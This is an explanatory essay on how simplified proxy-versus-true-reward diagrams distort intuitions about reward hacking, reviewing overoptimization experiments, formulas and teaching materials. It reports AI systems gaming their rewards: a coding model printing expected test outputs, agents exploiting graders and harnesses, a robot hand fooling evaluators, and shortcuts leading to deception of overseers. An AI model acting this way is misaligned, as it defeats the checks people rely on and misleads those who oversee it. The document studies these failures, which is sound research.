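# How simplified teaching diagrams shape intuitions about reward hacking

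## Reward hacking and the picture used to teach it

Reward hacking happens when an AI system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the score instead of doing the task its designers intended. It happens because designers can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they train the system on something they can measure, and the system gets good at that. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a well-known early case from a boat-racing game, in which the boat circled to collect power-ups and ignored the course.

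Courses on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, often explain reward hacking with a single graph. The measured score keeps climbing, while true quality climbs with it for a while, then peaks and falls. Experiments have produced curves like this, but it is only one shape, and the term reward hacking covers very different events, from padded answers to rewritten test files. Someone who knows the subject mainly through the graph could expect real systems to behave in ways the evidence does not support.

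### Proxy, true and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score that training or selection actually maximizes. The true reward is how well the system does what its designers want, and usually nobody can measure it directly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the two the proxy gap. In its account, reward hacking occurs when optimization moves a model towards outputs that raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

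*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the everyday example of universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. The rating is the proxy reward. The true reward is something like how well the university educates people, which no table of figures captures. A gold reward is a measurable stand-in for the true reward that researchers use to check the proxy. For the universities, it might be the judgment of a panel of assessors who spend a year on each campus. This would cost too much for an annual ranking, and although it would be a better guide than the rating, it would still only approximate how well the university educates people.

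With a chatbot, the true reward is whether an answer helps the person who asked, and the proxy is often the output of another model that has learned to predict which answers people like. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the example of chatbots that learn to write long, confident-sounding answers that score well but are no more helpful. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain that if longer answers are always better in the examples the scoring model learns from, it will learn to reward length well past the point where extra words add anything. They report very long answers from optimized models in their other experiments. In this study, a large scoring model provided the gold reward in place of human judges.

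### How training and selection push on a proxy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer, and it gives each answer a single score. Reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

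Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the same loop but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as unit tests for code or a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution. The name dates from work on the Tülu 3 models in autumn 2024, according to the RLHF Book, the online edition of Lambert's textbook. Flattery does not affect the result of a unit test, but the check is narrow. Wang and colleagues point out that a rigorous derivation and a guess with invented reasoning get the same score if both reach the right answer.

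Best-of-n sampling involves no training and, as Lambert stresses, leaves the model unchanged. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Selection alone can still over-optimize a proxy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that drawing more samples can worsen performance because of reward hacking.

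Optimization pressure is how strongly any of these methods optimizes the proxy. Researchers measure it by the number of training steps, the number of samples, the size of the model, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's output distribution has moved from that of the model it started as. They estimate KL divergence by sampling answers from the trained model, taking the natural logarithm of the probability it gave each answer, subtracting the logarithm of the probability the starting model gave the same answer, and averaging the differences. The result is zero if the distribution hasn't changed. If the trained model gives each of its answers twice the probability that the starting model did, the result is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

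For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for a thousand samples and only about 10 for sixty thousand. RLHF training usually subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to stop the model drifting too far. Newer kinds of training use this penalty less often. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course, Lambert lists recent recipes for training AI agents that omit it, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

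### Goodhart's law, overoptimization and overfitting

The general principle is older than modern machine learning. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is liable to break down when policymakers use it "for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which Lambert credits to a 1996 essay by K. Hoskin. The teaching graph goes further than either wording because it shows the true reward peaking and then falling. A measure can stop being informative while the true reward levels off, or even while it rises more slowly than the proxy.

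The graph depicts overoptimization, in which pushing the proxy higher lowers the true reward. Lambert's definition of the term includes the whole curve, with the true objective getting better and then worse. Gao and colleagues regard the overoptimization of reward models as a special case of reward hacking, and the wider category plausibly includes cases where the true reward never declines. Suppose a coding model cannot solve a problem and learns to write a program that recognizes the visible tests and prints the expected outputs. Its proxy reward jumps from failure to full marks while its true reward stays at zero, and most people would still call that reward hacking.

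Keeping the two terms apart also shows how two seemingly inconsistent remarks by Lambert can both be true. Lambert concludes that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models are. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, however, Lambert describes reward hacking on verifiable and agentic tasks (those in which a model works through many steps with tools), where models exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into a single rate, because exploiting a learned reward, gaming visible tests, manipulating the software environment and neglecting unmeasured aspects of quality are distinct mechanisms.

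Researchers have tried to define reward hacking exactly, but they disagree about what counts. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, or rules for choosing actions, where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. They give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the latter. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the reward still leaves out the kitchen.

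Hackability is a property of the two rewards. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, knowing that a pair is hackable does not settle whether the policy that training produces is good or bad. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a case as reward hacking if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the policy the designer started with. One of its examples is a traffic simulation with average speed as the proxy. The automated cars learn to block highway on-ramps, so traffic on the main road flows freely while the cars on the ramps stop completely. Average speed rises, but the true reward drops below that of typical human driving, so this counts as reward hacking.

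Overfitting is a different failure from overoptimization, though their graphs look much the same. A model that overfits has memorized its training examples, so its accuracy rises on those examples and falls on unseen ones. Both numbers measure the same task, as Lambert points out, and fresh data exposes the problem. In overoptimization, the model gets better at the proxy on new prompts as well as old ones, but the proxy itself is flawed. A fresh test set scored by the same reward model would not reveal the problem.

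In practice, overfitting and over-optimization overlap a little. Gao and colleagues observe that overfitting can itself count as a Goodhart effect, where the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples. A reward model can also overfit the human comparisons it was trained on, and Lambert lists this among the possible causes of over-optimization.

### The single-curve diagram

The single-curve diagram shows optimization pressure on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. Its two lines, proxy reward and true reward, start close together and rise together. The proxy line keeps rising to the edge of the picture, while the true line rises more slowly, peaks once and then falls. Skalse and colleagues print a version with a caption describing this pattern, and Lambert calls the one in the textbook "a sketch" of a plot that recurs in RLHF training.

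Overoptimization begins at the peak, but not every definition of reward hacking starts there. Under the threshold in *Correlated Proxies*, the stretch just past the peak does not yet count as hacking, because the true reward is falling but still higher than at the start. A teacher will naturally point to the peak, since more optimization raises the true reward until then and lowers it afterward, and the lesson seems to be that one should stop there.

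The diagram also shows the true reward, which someone running a real training job usually can't measure directly, though they can track the proxy at each step. Lambert describes such runs as looking healthy while the downstream evaluations peak and decline.

### Six beliefs a viewer may take from it

No published study seems to have measured what alignment students or practitioners take from this picture. The six beliefs below are inferences from what the drawing shows and leaves out, and some may well be correct for some systems.

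1. Early optimization always helps. Both lines rise at the left edge, so a little optimization looks better than none. The definition of hackability in Skalse and colleagues carries no such guarantee. They make no assumption about the path that optimization takes, and the first step could be a bad one.

2. There is exactly one turning point. The true line goes up once and comes down once. A viewer has no reason to expect a true reward that recovers after a fall, or one that never turns down at all.

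3. Decline is gradual, so there is warning. A rounded hump suggests that somebody watching closely would notice the slope changing. Yet in the same passage as their own diagram Skalse and colleagues write that reward hacking "can occur suddenly", and cite earlier experiments with a phase transition, meaning an abrupt change in behavior, at which the true reward collapsed while the proxy continued to rise.

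4. Every run follows the same curve. One drawing has to stand for all systems, and it has no error bars. In an earlier study by Pan and colleagues, which Skalse and colleagues summarize, optimizing a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five settings out of nine.

5. The horizontal axis is one dial, and stopping in time is safe. Training steps, samples and KL divergence can all go on that axis, which makes them look interchangeable. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses up far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling does, and they advise against using it to compare the two. Steps and KL divergence can part company even within one run. Lambert shows a run on a small open model in which the verifiable reward climbs over about a million episodes while the KL divergence rises and then wanders. Stopping in time also depends on knowing where the peak is.

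6. The harm is only lower quality on the same task. The vertical axis has room for one quantity, so the worst outcome it can display is a low value of that quantity. Wang and colleagues review evidence that models which learn harmless-looking shortcuts can go on to deception and to gaming the people or programs that oversee them. A falling line for answer quality would not register that.

The sections that follow test these beliefs against theory, experiments and observed systems. A diagram can accurately summarize one experiment and still give readers wrong beliefs about others. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward rose at first and fell later, so the picture is a fair summary of what they saw. But their ground truth was a model. In the forum post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the paper's first author, leogao, says that the setup does not directly capture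 any mismatch between the ground-truth labels and what people actually intend, and that this mismatch plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying the right objective. Gao and colleagues also urge caution about extrapolating from their curves, because models capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model might not follow them.

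## What courses and textbooks draw

The single-curve diagram appears in many teaching materials on reward hacking, but the versions differ in what they put on the axes and how much they claim. The materials compared below are a convenience sample: three textbooks, a set of lecture slides, two introductory courses with public outlines, and some free lessons and reference pages that come up in web searches for reward hacking or Goodhart's law. This sample favors free, English-language materials, so its proportions are weak evidence about teaching materials in general. It covers what teachers present to students and doesn't measure what students learn.

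Lambert's RLHF Book and the 2026 lectures that go with it are for people who want to train language models. Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) covers reward hacking in the chapter *Single-Agent Safety*, under the name proxy gaming. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) has an online textbook that introduces Goodhart's law in *Optimization*.

*Reward Hacking and Goodhart's Law* is a free, hour-long lesson for programmers, built around the study by Gao and colleagues. AgentWiki's reference page *Reward Overoptimization* covers the same study. The similarly titled *Reward Hacking & Goodhart* is a free lesson for day 27 of a sixty-day course.

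| Material | What it shows | Horizontal axis | Data or sketch | Caveat about the shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF Book | Training reward climbs, downstream quality peaks and declines | Training steps | Sketch, with one measured plot | Caption calls it a sketch |
| Lambert, 2026 lecture | Curves from the original study | KL divergence | Data | The gold model is another proxy |
| *Single-Agent Safety* | Proxy and target drift apart | Optimization pressure | General illustration | This happens "often"; some proxies hold up better |
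| CeSIA | Cartoon about Goodhart's law | None | Cartoon | Sudden changes, mentioned in the text |
| *Reward Hacking and Goodhart's Law* | Formulas and a simulator | Square root of KL divergence | Toy model | None |
| *Reward Hacking & Goodhart* | True quality peaks, proxy runs away | Answer length | Toy model | None |
| AgentWiki | Formulas and sample code | KL divergence | Unsourced coefficients | None |

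### Lambert's sketch and the measurements beside it

An earlier version of the textbook chapter, Lambert's *Over Optimization*, has a caption that only names the drawing's two lines, so a reader could easily mistake the drawing for a plot of a real run. The text below it describes a training loss that goes up, levels off and then goes down, which matches neither line. Training is supposed to push a loss down, and the line that falls in the drawing represents the downstream evaluations. The current RLHF Book fixes both problems by including the word "sketch" in the caption and attributing the steady climb to the training reward and the decline to downstream quality.

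The chapter also reprints a measured plot from a 2022 experiment at Anthropic by Bai and colleagues. They split a set of human preference comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. Then they trained a chatbot against one reward model and scored it with both. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped transferring to the second. This finding is weaker than the drawing suggests, because it is consistent with a score that levels off as well as one that falls. Both reward models also learned from the same pool of comparisons. If the people who made those comparisons were biased toward long answers, both models would probably learn that bias, and the test would miss it.

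Lambert writes that overoptimization is "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward comes from a learned model, whereas reward functions in traditional reinforcement learning are meant to capture the task fully. The lecture has a similar line, that optimizing a proxy hard enough "always breaks it". Some gap between proxy and true reward probably is unavoidable, since it is hard to see how anyone could remove every error from a learned reward model. But a training run may not pass a peak, because it may stop first or never reach the answers that the reward model gets wrong. Lambert's own introduction to RLHF says that users often get the model that exists once training is complete and performance has saturated, which sounds more like a plateau. The lecture's "hard enough" allows for these cases more clearly than the book's "unavoidable", and a student who reads that word near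 a drawing with one peak could easily conclude that every run passes a peak.

Some of the chapter doesn't fit on the drawing. Lambert distinguishes a falling score from a model that feels worse to use (wordy, sycophantic or rigid) without measurable reward hacking. In another well-known example, early chatbots refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which just means stopping a program. Lambert thinks it inaccurate to blame the training method, and points to the developers' guidelines for training data and to deployment settings such as the system prompt. The main issue would not have been how much the model was optimized for the same reward.

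The lecture gives more detail than the book on where the picture comes from. Lambert introduces "the recurring shape of RLHF training runs" in general terms, then shows the curves from Gao and colleagues for best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning. According to the slide notes, reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL divergence, and under it the gold reward fell much more steeply for small reward models. With larger reward models, the drop came later and was gentler. The next slide explains that a gold model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) labeled the comparisons, and proxy models with three million to three billion parameters learned from those labels.

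The same slide includes the caveat that the gold model is itself a proxy, so real models will diverge "slightly differently". The caveat is right, but "slightly" is a guess, because an experiment in which a model supplies the ground truth can't measure how much the curves would change if people supplied it instead.

### From plot to sketch

The usual drawing leaves out most of what Gao and colleagues measured. Their plots show the KL divergence at which a model's gold reward peaked. If a drawing has only "training steps" or "optimization pressure" along the bottom, with no numbers, readers can't tell where the peak falls. Gao and colleagues also plotted a separate curve for each size of reward model, and plotted best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning separately. The drawing merges all of these into one smooth hump, which looks more like the gentle downturn of a large reward model than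 the sharp downturn of a small one. It doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary. It also presents as true quality a line that originally showed the output of a six-billion-parameter model.

Most of these omissions are reasonable in a picture that has to fit on a slide. Relabeling "gold model score" as "true quality" seems the most harmful, because it removes the reason for the caveat in Lambert's lecture. Someone who sees only the new label has no reason to wonder what the gold model gets wrong. Merging the curves also matters, since the differences between them affect how much warning a developer could expect.

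Some lessons also get the experiment wrong. A fixed gold model generated the labels used to train the proxies, and the curves in Lambert's lecture compare proxies of different sizes. *Reward Hacking and Goodhart's Law* instead says that the researchers trained the gold model on 100,000 labels and the proxies on subsets of the same data, from 1,000 to 30,000 labels. In that version, a proxy differs from the gold model only because it was trained on less data, so the obvious remedy is to collect more.

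Another problem is that the lesson's formulas contradict its glossary. The lesson gives the gold reward as α*d* − β*d*², where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and the proxy reward as the same expression with a smaller β. Any curve of this form peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls, so the proxy must eventually fall too. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.1 for the gold reward and 0.02 for the proxy, the gold reward peaks at a distance of 5 and is back at its starting value by 10, while the proxy peaks at 25. But the glossary defines the over-optimization curve as one on which the proxy climbs and only the gold reward falls. It also gives the curve's nickname as "the reward-hacking U-curve", although the gold reward traces an upside-down U.

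AgentWiki gives one formula for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning: a constant times the square root of the KL divergence, minus another constant times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted that form only to best-of-n, and their formula for reinforcement learning includes a logarithm. The wiki then derives the position of the peak and supplies code to compute it, with unsourced coefficients for a "small" and a "large" reward model. The code puts the two peaks at about 156 and 711 nats. A user would have to draw more than 10⁶⁸ answers to a single prompt to reach the first peak by best-of-n sampling. The page's opening sentence allows that true quality may plateau instead of declining, but a few lines later the page presents only an inverted U.

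Lessons like this get copied, so one person's mistake can reach students in several places. AI From Scratch's *Reward Hacking and Goodhart's Law*, on another site, has the same title and opening sentences.

### The curve as a general law

After describing the experiment, *Reward Hacking and Goodhart's Law* says, "The fall is inevitable." It extends this claim to four kinds of failure that it describes as forms of one problem: padded answers, sycophancy, written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, and tampering with the evaluator. A common cause is plausible, since in each case a system scores well without doing what people wanted. But the lesson's curves come from models that wrote answers for a learned reward model to score. They are not evidence that an agent editing its own tests will first get better at the task and then gradually worse.

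The same lesson lists partial defenses and concludes that they "move the curve's peak further out", which it describes as often enough for a commercial product but never enough to call alignment solved. This may fairly describe one of them, an ensemble of reward models in which the optimizer gets the lowest score any model gives. It doesn't describe early stopping, also on the list, which ends the run before the peak without moving it. Other defenses might remove an exploit so that no fall occurs, or make the fall shallower. In Lambert's account, a larger reward model makes the downturn both later and gentler, and only the delay involves moving the peak. A student who thinks every defense moves the peak will ask how much further it is safe to train, but for a coding agent with access to its own tests, it is probably more useful to ask whether an exploit is still there.

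The lesson describes a case that its summary doesn't cover, in which the reward model has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that a few rare answers get enormously inflated scores. A model can then get a very high proxy reward while its true reward stays at the starting level, even with a limit on KL divergence.

*Reward Hacking & Goodhart* goes furthest, claiming that "you have the whole problem on one chart" once you leave out the neural network. It presents later failures, including deceptive behavior, as richer versions of the same divergence. The lesson does give a good short argument for why a proxy should fail. People choose a proxy because it tracks the goal over the range they have observed, but an optimizer looks for the highest proxy score anywhere, which may lie well outside that range. For example, longer answers were more helpful up to a point, but the longest possible answer is not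 the most helpful.

This is a reason to distrust the answer with the highest score, but not to expect a smooth rise and fall before reaching it. The horizontal axis in this lesson is answer length, so the chart arranges answers from short to long, regardless of the order in which a model might produce them during training. A model that found very long answers early could go straight from short answers to very long ones, skipping the moderate lengths where quality peaks. The accompanying program can't test any of this, because its code specifies that true quality declines beyond a moderate length. Oakland University's *Reward Hacking Demo* is also a simulation with invented scoring rules, but it at least describes itself as a stylized demo.

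### Hedges in the safety textbooks

Hendrycks's chapter *Single-Agent Safety* is more careful. It treats optimization pressure as depending on the incentives, the optimizer's capability and the time available. As the pressure grows, the correlation between proxy and goal weakens "in many cases", and it can vanish or sometimes reverse. Hendrycks also objects to the popular wording of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", because it makes robustness sound all-or-nothing when some proxies withstand much more pressure than others. A diagram would need two or three curves on the same axes to show this difference.

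The chapter fits the boat race to the rise-and-fall pattern. Pursuing points first taught the system to steer the boat, as the designers wanted, and it got stuck in a loop only under further pressure. The chapter's healthcare example doesn't follow this pattern. A 2019 study found that an American healthcare algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were, because it used past spending as a measure of health and these patients had historically received less care. That proxy was wrong from the start and did harm without being pushed past a peak.

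People who retell the material sometimes drop these hedges. Clawdemy's *Summary*, a lesson that draws on Hendrycks, says the correlation between proxy and goal "eventually" breaks and doesn't suggest that it might hold. The review questions in the textbook's online edition, AI Safety Book's *Robustness*, don't rely on a curve either. They use the example of colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. People cut off the tails and let the rats go, and the rat population grew.

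In the French textbook, CeSIA includes an important caveat about possible phase transitions, where a moderate increase in optimization power produces a drastic increase in reward hacking, but doesn't graph one. The only illustration is the cartoon, which has nothing to do with timing. A student who reads this textbook and then sees Lambert's drawing has two different ideas of how reward hacking arises, but only Lambert's has a picture to help them remember it.

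A teaching post by Synthesis AI similarly warns that hacking which is absent in a model with 500,000 parameters can "explode" once capacity passes some larger threshold. That threshold is a difference in size between models, so someone watching a single training run would never see it crossed.

### Courses that teach by example

Neither of the two introductory courses seems to depend on the diagram. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has no unit named for reward hacking in its current technical course, according to the outline in *Unit 1*. *Unit 2* has one lesson on RLHF, with three core readings that should take 35 minutes. One of them, a BlueDot Impact article on the problems with RLHF, treats reward hacking as a form of deception and explains it entirely through stories, without a curve. One story is the boat race, in which the system scored 20% higher than human players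 on average. Another is about a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but placed itself between the ball and the camera, and the human evaluators thought it had succeeded.

BlueDot Impact used to give the subject more time. *Unit 3*, from an earlier course, has two hours and 20 minutes of resources on learning from human or AI feedback, including a long survey of the method's open problems. In another older unit, *Resources*, BlueDot Impact expected students to define reward hacking and examine whether it could contribute to a catastrophic failure.

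The other course, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) from MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), is an eight-week reading group that covers reward hacking and RLHF in *Week 2*. The core readings for that week include a DeepMind article on systems that satisfy the letter of their instructions and a 2024 study in which language models learned through RLHF to mislead the people evaluating them. The recommended readings include a 2025 paper by Anthropic and Redwood Research on misalignment that grew out of reward hacking in production training. Neither list includes the study by Gao and colleagues.

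So the diagram may be more typical of lessons about RLHF training and Goodhart's law than of general introductions to AI safety. Teaching by example also has a weakness. The story of the boat race usually starts when the boat is already going in circles, so students don't learn when the behavior began or whether anyone could have predicted it. But the story also gives them no particular reason to believe in a single peak or a safe place to stop.

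### A caption that limits the claim

The sketch can be printed without overstating it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a research paper that compares reward hacking in training, selection and prompt revision, includes the single-curve diagram with a caption stating that the pattern is illustrative, that it is not experimental data, and that not every proxy produces it. No lesson or textbook in the sample gives as complete a warning with its own picture.

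Wahi supports the caption with a counterexample in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, such as five extra points for every answer. This proxy still ranks all answers in the right order, so best-of-n sampling picks an answer that is also the best by the true reward, and drawing more samples can't cause a systematic decline in true reward. To produce the curve, the proxy's errors have to favor bad answers that the optimizer can find.

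The paper also describes a case in which reward hacking did not change true quality. An automated process was revising the prompt of a defect-finding system, and an AI judge scored the system's rationales. One revision raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the vocabulary the judge preferred, while the system's precision did not change. On the usual diagram, the pass rate would be a steep line above a flat line for precision.

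## Experiments that substitute a measurable score for true quality

To plot the lower line of the diagram, researchers have to measure true quality repeatedly as optimization increases, which is expensive when people do the judging. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this for models that summarize Reddit posts, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained a range of models against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written reference summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

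This is probably the best early evidence for the teaching picture, because the lower line comes from human judgments. However, each penalty strength produced a different model, so the curve compares finished models and doesn't trace a single training run. The researchers also tested ROUGE, an older automatic score based on the words a summary shares with a reference summary. They generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they selected summaries with their reward models.

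The reward models had flaws, including a bias toward length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) relied partly on a cheaper test, the split-data experiment that Lambert reprints, which uses a second reward model to check the first. They ran it with chatbots of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In every case, the two reward models' scores agreed early in training and diverged later. Larger reward models were more robust. The researchers call these experiments inconclusive because the two reward models could share flaws.

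When small reward models trained the chatbots and the largest one graded them, performance eventually became poor. Some other runs became unstable and the researchers cut them off, so those curves don't show what would have happened next. In a separate check, crowdworkers compared snapshots of chatbots from different points in training. The chatbots improved considerably, though the improvement didn't match what the reward models had predicted.

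A single curve can't represent one episode from the same project. Many early chatbots gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues came to believe that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. Harmlessness scores had reached the extreme upper end of the range in the reward model's training data, but helpfulness scores had not. The run had passed the peak for harmlessness but not the one for helpfulness, so stopping earlier would have reduced the first problem and worsened the second. The researchers partly solved this by training on a larger share of prompts about helpfulness.

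### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues needed more measurements than they could afford to collect from human labelers, so they used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to mark the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and recorded how the gold score changed.

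"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" measures optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the initial one. Bai and colleagues had already noticed that reward rises nearly linearly with *d* for much of training. They explain that when training changes a model slightly, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while the reward should grow in proportion to the change itself. Reward should therefore be proportional to *d*, at least until the change becomes large.

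If *R* is the gold reward, set to zero for the starting model, the two formulas are:

- Best-of-n sampling: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

In both formulas, α represents the gain from optimization and β represents how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for proxies of every size and vary only β.

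Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data for at most 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also saw similar-looking curves in a second setting, in which models answer questions with the help of web pages. The rise and fall looks like a regular effect for this kind of task and proxy.

### A worked example

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. These numbers are invented, and using the same pair for both methods is a simplification, so the heights of the two curves can't be compared.

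For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at 0.625 when *d* = α/(2β) = 1.25. This corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.56, or about 12 samples. The reward returns to zero at *d* = α/β = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, and falls to −0.84 by 60,000 samples.

For reinforcement learning, the reward peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1 = 1.5, which gives a *d* of about 4.5 and a KL divergence of about 20. It returns to zero where log *d* = α/β = 2.5, at a KL divergence of about 148.

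The table gives the position of each peak on several possible horizontal axes. The last column gives it as a share of the distance from the starting model to the point where the reward returns to zero.

| Method | Horizontal axis | Peak | Back at zero | Position of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | *d* | 1.25 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Best-of-n | KL divergence | 1.56 | 6.25 | 25% |
| Best-of-n | Samples, logarithmic scale | 12 | 1,400 | 34% |
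| Best-of-n | Samples, ordinary scale | 12 | 1,400 | Under 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | *d* | 4.5 | 12.2 | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning | KL divergence | 20 | 148 | 14% |

The best-of-n curve is a symmetrical hump when plotted against *d*, the square root of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues show this version by putting KL divergence on a square-root scale. The curve climbs quickly and declines slowly when plotted against KL divergence on a linear scale, and it becomes a spike at the left edge with a very long tail when plotted against the number of samples. All three are legitimate plots of the same numbers, but a student who judges steepness by eye would get a different idea of the danger from each.

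In the example, overshooting by drawing 24 samples when 12 would have been ideal reduces the gold reward by less than 4%. Overshooting can do more harm in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that lasts twice as long as it should then loses about 39% of its peak gain. The formula gives this percentage for any values of α and β.

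The peak's location, by contrast, is very sensitive to β. If a better reward model lowers β from 0.4 to 0.3, the reinforcement learning peak moves from a KL divergence of about 20 to about 106, and the best-of-n peak moves from about 12 samples to about 43. A developer who knew the curve's shape but had only a rough estimate of β could badly misjudge when to stop optimizing.

### What the formulas leave open

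The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the starting model, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an additional coefficient. This matters for the belief that early optimization always helps, because with any positive β the formula has the gold reward rising at first, and so can't describe a run in which the first steps did harm. The measured scores rose and then fell, which is good evidence for a hump in these experiments. Both formulas allow only one turning point, so the smooth fitted curves add nothing to that evidence.

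The upper line, which shows the proxy scores, was harder to describe than the lower one. The researchers could not find a satisfactory formula for it, and their attempts predicted scores that were too low at large KL divergences. Teaching diagrams usually show the proxy as the simpler line.

The labels were also much more consistent than human ones, because the gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher, even if the difference was tiny. Gao and colleagues tried adding some randomness, but the results were noisier and they went back to consistent labels. By comparison, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time in the study by Bai and colleagues, and the labelers and researchers in the summarization study agreed 77% of the time on a subset of comparisons.

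Two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices and didn't follow the trend, so the researchers excluded them. That seems reasonable for fitting a curve, but it means the formulas describe only proxies that learned something about the gold model's preferences. Reward models of every size also did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the results, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

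The evidence about larger language models is thin. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Extending that result to models hundreds of times larger would be risky. The researchers themselves warn that abrupt changes could break the trends in more capable models.

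Gao and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty helps. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold reward there was about the same as in an unpenalized run at the same divergence. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, so the gap between them widened. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more generally, choosing a penalty poses the same problem as choosing when to stop, because both require some idea of where the gold reward peaks.

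The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. In the paper's results for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy score never fell as the number of samples grew, but the gold score fell and then recovered. With ten samples, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 30 it selected an answer about stirring liquids (−0.15), and with 100 it selected one about a tornado (−0.34). The gold score then rose to 0.27 for a bore hole and reached 0.55 for a pothole at 30,000 samples.

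On this riddle the gold reward rose, fell and rose again. The gold model also scored the pothole higher than the sponge, which is the correct answer. A person grading the same answers would have put the peak at ten samples. One riddle is little evidence about the average, but it shows that the gold model can be wrong.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train the language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. They make the preferred answer in each comparison more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these algorithms, DPO, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summarization data. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. In place of the gold reward,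 they used the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

Most of the results were hump-shaped. Models with loose constraints often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the largest showed little or none when trained with IPO. A student who expects every run to peak and then decline would be wrong about that last case, at least over the range the researchers tested.

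The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data support a hump-shaped curve but don't show which equation describes it.

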